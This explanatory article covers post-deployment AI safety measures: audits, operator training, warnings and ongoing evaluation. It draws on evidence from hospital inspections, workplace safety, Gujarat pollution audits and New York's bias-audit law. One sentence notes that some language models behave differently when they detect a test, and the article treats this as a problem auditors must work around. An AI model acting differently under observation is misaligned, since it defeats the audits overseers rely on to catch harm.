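# Audits, operator training, warnings and ongoing evaluation of AI systems in use

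## Safety measures that act after a system is in use

Post-deployment safety measures reduce the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system does once it is in use. They matter because tests before release cannot reproduce every setting in which a system will be used. Four measures are common across industries: auditing the system, training its operators, posting warnings, and measuring its behaviour for as long as it runs. Airlines, hospitals, road authorities and factory inspectors used these measures long before anyone applied them to AI, and much of the evidence about them comes from those fields.

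### One hospital, four measures

Suppose a hospital buys a model to detect patients whose condition is getting worse. Every fifteen minutes, the model reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and latest blood results, calculates a risk score, and sends an alert to a nurse's phone if the score passes a threshold. The company that built the model is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The nurse is the operator, a term that covers anyone who runs or supervises a system or acts on its output. The patient is the affected person, who doesn't use the software but bears the harm if it fails.

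The model in this example has a fault that can make it miss internal bleeding in patients who take beta blockers, a common class of heart drug that slows the pulse. Such a patient can bleed without the racing pulse that the model has learned to associate with bleeding, so her score stays low and the phone gives no alert.

An audit is a bounded examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in findings. An auditor might take six months of records, list every patient who went to intensive care as an emergency, and count how many the model had flagged beforehand. If the model flagged 80% of those who took no beta blockers and 45% of those who did, the auditor would report the gap as a finding. Operator training would teach the nurses that a patient may be unstable even when the phone is silent, preferably by having them work through cases that the model missed. A posted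 warning is a label, notice, disclaimer or alert that tells people of a hazard without removing it. The hospital could add a line beside the score saying that it is less reliable for patients on beta blockers. Ongoing evaluation is repeated or continuous measurement of a system's behaviour while it is in use. The hospital would repeat the auditor's count every week and look for changes, for instance after the provider ships an update.

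Training and warnings act directly on people's behaviour. If the nurse remembers her training or reads the warning, she examines the patient herself and may prevent the harm. Audits and ongoing evaluation produce information, such as the auditor's 45% figure, which can prevent harm only after the provider retrains the model, the hospital orders extra checks, or someone switches the alerts off. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) describes a similar division by time, with design decisions before use, operational decisions during use and review afterwards. Review covers a system's past actions, so it can happen while the system is still running, but it does not itself change the outputs.

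System safety, the branch of engineering that treats accidents as products of machines, people and institutions together, gives a more exact account. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four conditions that the controller of any process, human or machine, must meet. It needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the state of the process, a way to observe that state, and a model of how the process behaves. Audits and ongoing evaluation are ways to observe the state. Training improves the nurse's model of the process, including her idea of when the software goes wrong. A hospital that measures its misses every week still has little power to reduce them if its contract gives it no say over the model and its wards have no staff to spare for extra checks.

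### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures by effectiveness in the hierarchy of controls. The best-known version is a pyramid from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) gives its five levels, listed below from most to least effective, with the hospital's options added.

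| Level | What it does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Stop scoring patients on beta blockers and have nurses examine them at fixed times |
| Substitution | Swaps the hazard for something less dangerous | Buy a model that also reads the patient's list of drugs |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between the hazard and people | Software books an hourly examination for these patients and locks the shift record until the nurse enters the result |
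| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Train the nurses, write a procedure, post a warning |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the exposed person | Goggles or gloves for a worker; no obvious equivalent for the patient |

The ranking rests on three principles that Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) draw from the safety literature in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*. First, harm comes from exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. Second, people are fallible, so a design that makes the unsafe step impossible should work better than one that relies on them to be careful. Third, measures near the top are, on average, harder to design and carry out. This difficulty largely explains why organisations so often settle for measures near the bottom.

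Training and warnings rank low on both of the other criteria because they leave the hazard in place and have to work every time someone encounters it. If nurses act on the warning in 95% of cases, and the model misses 50 of the hospital's patients a year because of beta blockers, two or three of those patients will go unexamined in an average year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A replacement model can also fail, but its failures do not depend on how busy the ward is.

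A car crash shows the same weakness outside medicine. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, acknowledged errors by both drivers. But Dobbe recounts that it also found the car's design had let the driver stay inattentive for long periods and use the automation in ways that contradicted the manufacturer's guidance and warnings. Dobbe takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson the general lesson that reducing operator errors requires changing the environment in which operators work.

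Safety bodies agree less about where warnings belong. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls*, the US workplace regulator OSHA groups warnings, procedures and training under administrative controls, while the American standard ANSI Z10 gives warnings their own level, just below engineering controls. The magazine reasons that a siren or a sign is a physical thing in the workplace but works only if the worker heeds it. It prefers active warnings, which go off when the hazard is present, to passive ones such as labels, which are always there and people learn to ignore. It ranks training last, below checklists, work practices and written procedures, because training changes the workplace least and requires the most from workers and supervisors.

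Medical versions add to the confusion by classifying warnings and reminders inconsistently. *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation* counts software that warns a prescriber about an overdose as an engineering control. By this definition, the deterioration alert on the nurse's phone is also an engineering control, even though she can ignore it as easily as a sign. Lan et al. (2025), in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations*, describe a simpler scale that ranks changes to systems above changes aimed at people, and includes both reminders and training in the lower group.

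Audits and ongoing evaluation don't fit well on the ladder because they find hazards rather than control them. Johnson describes a five-step decision process (anticipate, recognise, evaluate, control, confirm) that separates choosing a control from confirming that it works.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York has proposed a tentative hierarchy for AI. It places human-based control third of five levels, one level higher than NIOSH's pyramid places administrative controls, but calls its rank relative to the fourth level debatable. This uncertainty affects the part of the scale that matters most to a hospital relying on its nurses to catch a model's mistakes.

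### How hospitals' own fixes score

Hospitals have produced the largest body of work that applies such a ranking to real decisions. After a serious incident, staff usually investigate what led to it in a structured inquiry called a root cause analysis, then recommend changes. Researchers then grade the recommendations as strong, medium or weak on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong ones change equipment, buildings or processes so that safety depends less on what people do. Medium ones include checklists, audits and simulation training with refreshers. Weak ones include ordinary training, new written policies and warning labels.

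Three studies give an idea of the results. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded every recommendation from two years of serious-incident reports in Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled ten studies from several countries. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covered 300 Australian investigations from 2022 and 2023.

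| Study | Number graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 recommendations | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 gradings of 1,006 recommendations | 6% | 51% | 43% |

Strong measures are rare in every row. Training accounts for much of the difference between Hong Kong and Australia, making up 61% of the Hong Kong recommendations and 16% of the Australian gradings. The rows are not independent, because the pooled figures include the Hong Kong data. The pooled figures also leave out 1,317 recommendations that did not fit the scale, half of them too vague to classify.

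These studies are close to circular as a test of the hierarchy, though, because they count a recommendation to train staff as weak simply for being training, whatever happened on the ward afterwards. Kwok and colleagues say they did not review outcomes. Lea and colleagues found no study that comprehensively reported whether the incidents came back, and they write that healthcare uses these hierarchies "with minimal empirical evidence". The closest evidence on outcomes in their review comes from a study of American intensive care units in which local managers rated 277 completed actions. The managers judged that 47% had made things "much better", 37% "better", and none worse, but they were rating changes at their own hospitals and so were likely to be lenient.

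### The case against the ranking

Liberati and colleagues studied four British hospital teams that had searched for hazards before anything went wrong, and found that foresight did not lead to stronger safety measures than hindsight does. Of 42 planned measures, 35 were administrative and six were engineering controls. The other was a substitution, which replaced three types of pump for preventing blood clots with one standard type. The researchers suspect that the method of ranking measures by strength is wrong for hospitals, rather than that hospitals are bad at designing measures, and they give three reasons.

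Liberati and colleagues consider the categories superficial. "Training" covers both a lecture and an immersive group simulation, and the hierarchy ranks both equally low. It also doesn't account for how well a measure fits its hazard. If the nurses miss deteriorating patients because nobody told them that beta blockers slow the pulse, an hour's teaching addresses the cause, while a locked shift record may only add typing. The ranking is also based on a measure's content and excludes whatever helps it become established in an organisation, such as backing from managers and respected clinicians. Liberati and colleagues would prefer an unranked catalogue of strategies from which a hospital picks according to its setting.

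The point about fit is persuasive, and safety practitioners partly agree. Occupational Health & Safety acknowledges that a well-designed administrative control will often work better than a badly designed engineering one. But the British study classified measures without tracking their effects on patients, so it cannot show that the "weak" ones worked. It gives good reasons to doubt a mechanical use of the hierarchy, though it does not refute the general claim that measures that rely on human attention fail more often.

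### What rests on measured outcomes

Researchers have tested that claim better in workplaces, where they can count injuries. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety programmes that measured injuries or a close proxy. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Enforcement of safety law had smaller but fairly consistent effects. Safety training alone was ineffective, although the reviewers warn against taking this as a reason to abolish it. One trial in the review, among Dutch nurses, reported that needles with a safety device prevented injuries better when combined with an interactive workshop.

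Some training has a measurable effect. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes*, a review limited to training studies that counted injuries, includes a randomised trial among about 200 stone-quarry workers in India. One group had eleven sessions of teaching, group meetings and individual counselling over six months, and the other had a single standard session. Injuries in the intensive group fell by 12% from their starting level, with a margin of 3% to 21%. The programme aimed to get workers to wear protective eyewear, so the training reduced injuries through the use of equipment. The same review reports falls of 52% and 68% in two Italian factories that tried feedback and reinforcement, but those studies had no control group and did not report statistical significance.

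The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 42% of the programme evaluations as low quality, and their search ended in July 2015. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a follow-up by RAND Europe, examined 53 reviews published since then and found the underlying studies few, mixed and often poor. Many of them measured safety knowledge or attitudes instead of injuries. Only four of the reviews dealt with technology and engineering, compared with twelve on education and training and twelve on protective equipment and reducing exposure.

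Injury data therefore support one broad distinction in the ranking, that changing equipment or surroundings prevents more harm than trying to change the worker. Below that, the order rests mostly on engineering judgement about how much effort each measure demands of people. Dyreborg and colleagues had only one study of administrative controls, and they judged the evidence on training and on audits too weak to settle how well either works. They also counted injuries to the workers themselves, whereas the nurse who heeds a warning about the model is protecting someone else.

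## How an audit works and what makes it accurate

An audit reduces harm only if its findings are true and someone acts on them. Researchers have studied both conditions most closely in pollution control, workplace safety and hospital care, where they could check auditors' reports against independent measurements or count injuries and deaths afterwards.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor follows much the same steps with the hospital's deterioration model as with a textile factory. The factory example comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court ordered yearly environmental audits of heavily polluting plants in 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme in detail.

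The scope sets which system, sites and period the audit covers. In the hospital, it might be every adult ward over the past six months, which leaves out the children's ward. In Gujarat, whether a factory is audited depends on what it makes, how much waste water it discharges and where the water goes. A fault outside the scope will not appear in the findings, however carefully the auditors work.

The criteria are the standards that the auditor applies. Gujarat has numerical limits, such as 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic metre of gas in a boiler's chimney. "The model should be safe" is too vague to test. A usable criterion would be that the model flags as emergencies at least 75% of the patients who later go to intensive care, and at least 70% of those patients in every large group.

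Access determines what an auditor can find out. An auditor who sees only the alerts and the list of emergencies can count the misses. If she also has the drug records, she can discover that the misses cluster among patients on beta blockers. An auditor with access to the model itself can enter the same patient twice, with and without a racing pulse, and show why the score stays low. Gujarat's auditors spend about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, on dates fixed in advance, so a manager can run the filters harder on the day of the visit.

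Sampling means choosing which cases to examine, and testing means comparing each case with the criteria. In Gujarat, the auditor collects waste water from the plant's final outlet and gas from the boiler chimney, and a laboratory analyses them. In the hospital, a doctor who has not seen the model's scores could read each sampled record and judge whether the patient was deteriorating. If the auditor relied on the nurses' notes alone, she might count a patient as stable because the phone had not gone off and nobody had checked on the patient.

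A finding gives the criterion, the evidence and the size of the gap, and it should also give the uncertainty. If the model flagged 9 of 20 patients on beta blockers, the rate is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) is about 23% to 68%. If it flagged 90 of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 38% to 52%.

For corrective action, someone is assigned to close the gap by a certain date, and in the follow-up the auditor repeats the test to see whether it has closed. Gujarat's auditors send their readings and recommendations to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board, which can fine a plant, close it or have its water and electricity cut off. But Duflo and colleagues found that the board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality because it did not believe them.

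### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. A case drawn at random is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, an auditor who examines 300 cases has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of finding at least one failure. She needs to examine about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance.

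| True failure rate | 300 cases | 3,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can matter a great deal in software. A model that scores 500 patients every fifteen minutes produces 48,000 scores a day, and at that rate 48 of them would be wrong. The formula also shows that if *n* random cases contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so finding no failures in 300 cases is compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

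The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure she examines. If she recognises only half, *p* falls by half, and 3,000 cases give a 78% chance instead of 95%. The calculation also assumes a random draw from all cases. If the provider chooses the cases instead, it can reduce the chance, even to zero.

An auditor who suspects where the failures lie can find one with far fewer cases. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but every failure occurs among the 2% of patients who take a particular drug. Within that group the rate is 1 in 20, so 59 randomly chosen patients give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. That sample can't detect faults in other patients, so a sensible plan combines a targeted sample with a random sample of all patients.

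### Who does the audit

An internal audit is done by the organisation's own staff, such as a hospital's quality department. Internal auditors know the system, can easily get the data and can repeat the audit cheaply, but they report to managers whose decisions they may have to criticise.

An outside firm or institution conducts a third-party audit. It has no stake in earlier decisions, but it usually wants to be hired again. In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The same is true of the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools.

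In a government audit, usually called an inspection, officials whom the business does not choose have legal power to enter the premises and impose penalties. The weakness of inspections is that they reach too few businesses. According to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the US regulator OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. Governments often require third-party audits because they have too few inspectors of their own or, as in Gujarat, because their inspections have failed to enforce the rules.

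### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Gujarat had rules to keep auditors honest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. A proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying an average of about 24,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

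Duflo and colleagues worked with the Pollution Control Board to test a different arrangement in two industrial regions over 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants there that were liable to an audit by a private firm. The researchers chose about half at random to come under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
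- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out backchecks, which are unannounced repeat measurements that test whether an auditor reported truthfully. They covered a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

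Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the limit for suspended particles, but the backcheckers found 59% above it. In addition, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. If this was because plants had cleaned their emissions just enough to pass, the backcheckers' readings should have clustered there too, but only 19% did.

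Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could check whether the drop arose simply because more honest firms had joined the new scheme. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied.

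About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator used its powers. An accurate report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, compared with under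 10% for plants less than 50% over it.

The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because part of the fall comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 0.5% of readings reduces the effect to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11, which is borderline statistically significant. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

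The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but not supervised can keep the extra money or pass some back to the client. Backchecks do little if the plant still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the laboratory work.

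Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules declined during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This hints that accuracy pay itself had an effect, but it began for all of these plants at the same time, so some other change at the turn of the year could have contributed.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect how truthful their reports are, and that truthful reports can change behaviour when a regulator punishes bad results. It doesn't show how much Gujarat's plants would pollute without audits, because it compared two ways of auditing and had no group without them. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that, under the old rules, the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file one.

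The trial also lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300 per plant, but their estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up was incomplete.

For the hospital's model, the equivalent of a backcheck would be to have a second team re-read a random fifth of the patient records and compare its verdicts with the auditor's. This would cost the hospital less than a second full audit, and the auditor would not know which records the team would choose.

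### Inspections that carry penalties

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading because inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt. Injuries also tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspections. Employers' injury logs create a bias in the other direction. Inspectors make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall.

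California offered a way around these problems because its workplace regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which inspectors do not audit in the same way. Relative to the controls, injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 51%).

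In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported signs that the reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no loss of jobs, wages or sales. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. It disagreed with Levine's description of the study as a randomised trial, the strongest kind of evidence, because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had randomly picked firms to inspect. They had to build the control group themselves by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The department did note that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

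A larger study of a federal programme did have the lottery list. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme sends inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates, and for years it chose many of them by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces entered between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis specified in advance, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the inspection year and the next three. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and allowing for that raises the estimate to 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The result just missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

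*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, gives a much larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the difference may come from the control group. Within three years of the lottery, inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost it, which makes the two groups more alike, and the 4% figure does not correct for this. The longer period also gives more time for injuries to accumulate. Still, the smaller estimate deserves considerable weight because the researchers chose the method before they saw the results. Federal inspections probably prevent some injuries, but the two matching 9% figures make the size of the effect look more certain than it is.

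Li and Singleton (2017) used a different method in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. The programme has a cutoff above which a workplace is much more likely to be inspected, and workplaces just above and just below it should otherwise be nearly identical. From the jump in inspections at the cutoff, they estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting only those that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. The result applies to workplaces near the cutoff. According to the Maxwell School's summary of the published paper (2019), the effects were clearest in manufacturing and less evident in health services.

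### Choosing where to inspect

OSHA chooses which workplaces to inspect largely by past injury rates, which are a poor guide. A workplace with a terrible record may already have fixed its hazards, and one whose managers ignore inspectors will gain little from another visit. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces an inspection would help most. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces, with the same number of inspections. Picking the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, the researchers write in The Regulatory Review.

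These gains are estimates from past data, and OSHA would have to try the method to confirm them. Employers who worked out that the algorithm never chose firms like theirs might become careless. Levine warns that the California study could not measure how much the threat of an inspection improves safety at workplaces that inspectors never visit. Reserving part of the budget for random inspections would preserve some of that threat and let OSHA keep measuring whether its inspections work.

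### Behaviour under observation

People may behave differently while an inspector is in the building. American hospitals provide a good test of this, because the Joint Commission, which accredits them, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Its teams watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep records, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes how Harvard researchers used the surprise visits to compare patients admitted to the same hospitals a few weeks apart.

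The study covered Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22. This is equivalent to roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% for inspection weeks and 6.41% for the surrounding weeks.

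Because the hospitals did not know when the inspectors would come, differences between good and bad hospitals cannot explain the result. Chance is a more serious possibility because the interval comes close to zero. The researchers reshuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real dates gave a larger drop in mortality than 99.5% of the reshuffles.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Infections caught in hospital, which inspectors do look at, did not become rarer, and neither did most of the other safety problems the researchers counted. The researchers suggest that being watched made doctors and nurses more attentive in general. The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Accreditation may still have lasting value, because the comparison weeks came from hospitals that also faced regular inspection, so the study measures only the effect of having inspectors in the building.

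This attentiveness can mislead an auditor, because what she sees during a visit may be better than ordinary practice. Some language models pose a similar problem because they behave differently when they detect a test. One remedy is to examine records from before anyone knew of the audit. Six months of alerts from the deterioration model show how it and the nurses performed on ordinary days.

Surprise visits are another remedy, but the best direct test found no advantage. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. They told every hospital to expect inspectors on a known date, then sent the unannounced teams about three months early. Inspectors made about 16,000 ratings across 113 indicators. Full compliance was around 96% in both groups, and the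 surprise visits found 0.6 percentage points more shortcomings, a difference chance could easily explain. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 2.5 points.

Low stakes may explain the result. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. Danish accreditation was already mild, with no formal financial penalty for a bad survey. Gujarat's plants had far more to lose from an accurate reading. The Danish trial therefore shows that surprise adds little when nobody has much reason to prepare, and its result may not hold where a bad report means losing money or a licence.

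Some regulators have adopted short notice anyway. Australia began a trial in 2017 and later made short notice compulsory for accreditation visits to all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the protocol for a study of the policy. Supporters hope hospitals will stay ready all year instead of preparing for a known visit date.

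A hospital in Abu Dhabi shows how preparing for an audit on a known date can affect performance. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, tracked 27 measures there every month for four years, with an accreditation survey at the end of the first year. Before the survey, 74% of the measures were improving. Afterward, the trend worsened significantly on 48% of them and improved on 4%. Yet three years after the survey, average performance was still about 90%, roughly 20 percentage points higher than at the start.

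This suggests that an inspection can produce a lasting gain as well as a temporary one. But the study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, so other improvements over those years could explain the gain. Many of the measures also recorded whether staff had completed a form or an assessment, which is easier to change than whether patients recover.

Evidence on patient outcomes is broader but less controlled. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of accreditation and patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported none, and no study found overall harm. In several studies, hospitals that complied more closely with the standards had lower mortality, but this may be because well-run hospitals are better at both passing surveys and keeping patients alive.

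### Telling people how they did

Many audits carry no threat. In medicine, "audit and feedback" means measuring what a doctor or nurse does, comparing it with a standard and giving that person the result. For example, a family doctor might receive a letter comparing how often she prescribes antibiotics for colds with how often the most careful doctors nearby do.

The method has been tested in an unusually large number of trials. *Audit and feedback* (2026), the latest version of a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses health research, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most involved doctors, and most concerned prescribing or ordering tests. The reviewers could compare audit and feedback with a control group in 177 trials, which reported 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received the recommended drug.

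The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or got worse, and another quarter improved by more than 8.6 points. The mean gain was 6.2 points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) when the reviewers pooled the trials, giving larger ones more weight and accounting for multiple outcomes from the same trial. If 60 of 100 patients would otherwise have received the right treatment, a gain of 6.2 points would raise that to about 66. The median is a better guide to what a typical attempt achieves, because a minority of large successes raises the mean.

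The reviewers then looked for features that the more successful trials shared. Gains were larger when:

- performance had been poor to begin with;
- the data described the individual, rather than the whole team;
- the comparison was with top performers or a set benchmark, since comparison with the average of all colleagues made no clear difference;
- a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew took part;
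- the feedback involved discussion as well as written results;
- the recipient got help in using the feedback and a plan with specific steps.

Repeated feedback went with smaller gains, contrary to what the reviewers expected. They found no clear benefit from auditing more indicators at once.

At the hospital with the deterioration model, a useful report to a ward would compare that ward's rate of missed patients with the best ward's. A senior nurse whom the staff trust would present it and suggest one change, such as hourly examinations for patients on beta blockers. A yearly table of forty hospital-wide averages would lack nearly everything on the list.

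The trials show that feedback improves practice on average, but they provide much weaker evidence about which features to choose. Most of the listed features come from comparing different trials, and researchers who recruited a respected colleague may also have run a better programme in other ways. A few trials compared designs directly, and their results support comparing recipients with their peers and helping them identify the most urgent problems.

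The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. More than half of the groups in the trials also received some teaching, so part of the gain may have come from the teaching. The outcomes were clinicians' actions, such as writing a prescription, and these benefit patients only if the audit's standard is right.

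## Audits of AI systems in use

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that screens people for jobs or promotions. Employers have to publish the results, so researchers can examine them. The business under audit chooses and pays its auditor, which is the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

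### What New York requires of employers

The employer is the deployer here, and the law places its duties on the employer rather than on the provider, usually a software vendor. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's guidance, sets out three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have carried out a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year.
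- The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit. It gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how they fared, and how many the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.
- The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool, and name the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice gives applicants little power. An employer can post one general notice on its careers page, and after ten business days it covers every job the employer advertises. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law. But *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the employer need not offer anyone else a human review. An applicant who objects to the software may therefore have no option except to apply elsewhere.

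The rules on independence bar an auditor who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped to build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in either company. They don't stop the employer from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool and let its customers rely on that audit. The law doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result, although an employer whose tool discriminates may be breaking other laws.

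### Calculating the impact ratio

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

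US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The tool in the example just meets the rule, but with so few applicants the result is uncertain. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, a gap of ten or more would appear by chance about one time in six. The city lets the auditor decide whether there are enough data for a statistically significant audit.

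Applicants who don't state their sex or race create a larger problem. Suppose 20 more people of unknown sex applied and the tool rejected them all. The auditor would leave them out and still report an impact ratio of 0.8. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would be 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would be 0.96. An even split would leave it at 0.8. The auditor can't guess their sex from their names, because the city forbids inferred data.

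Gerchick and colleagues use a more general formula for cases where nobody knows how the missing applicants fared. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

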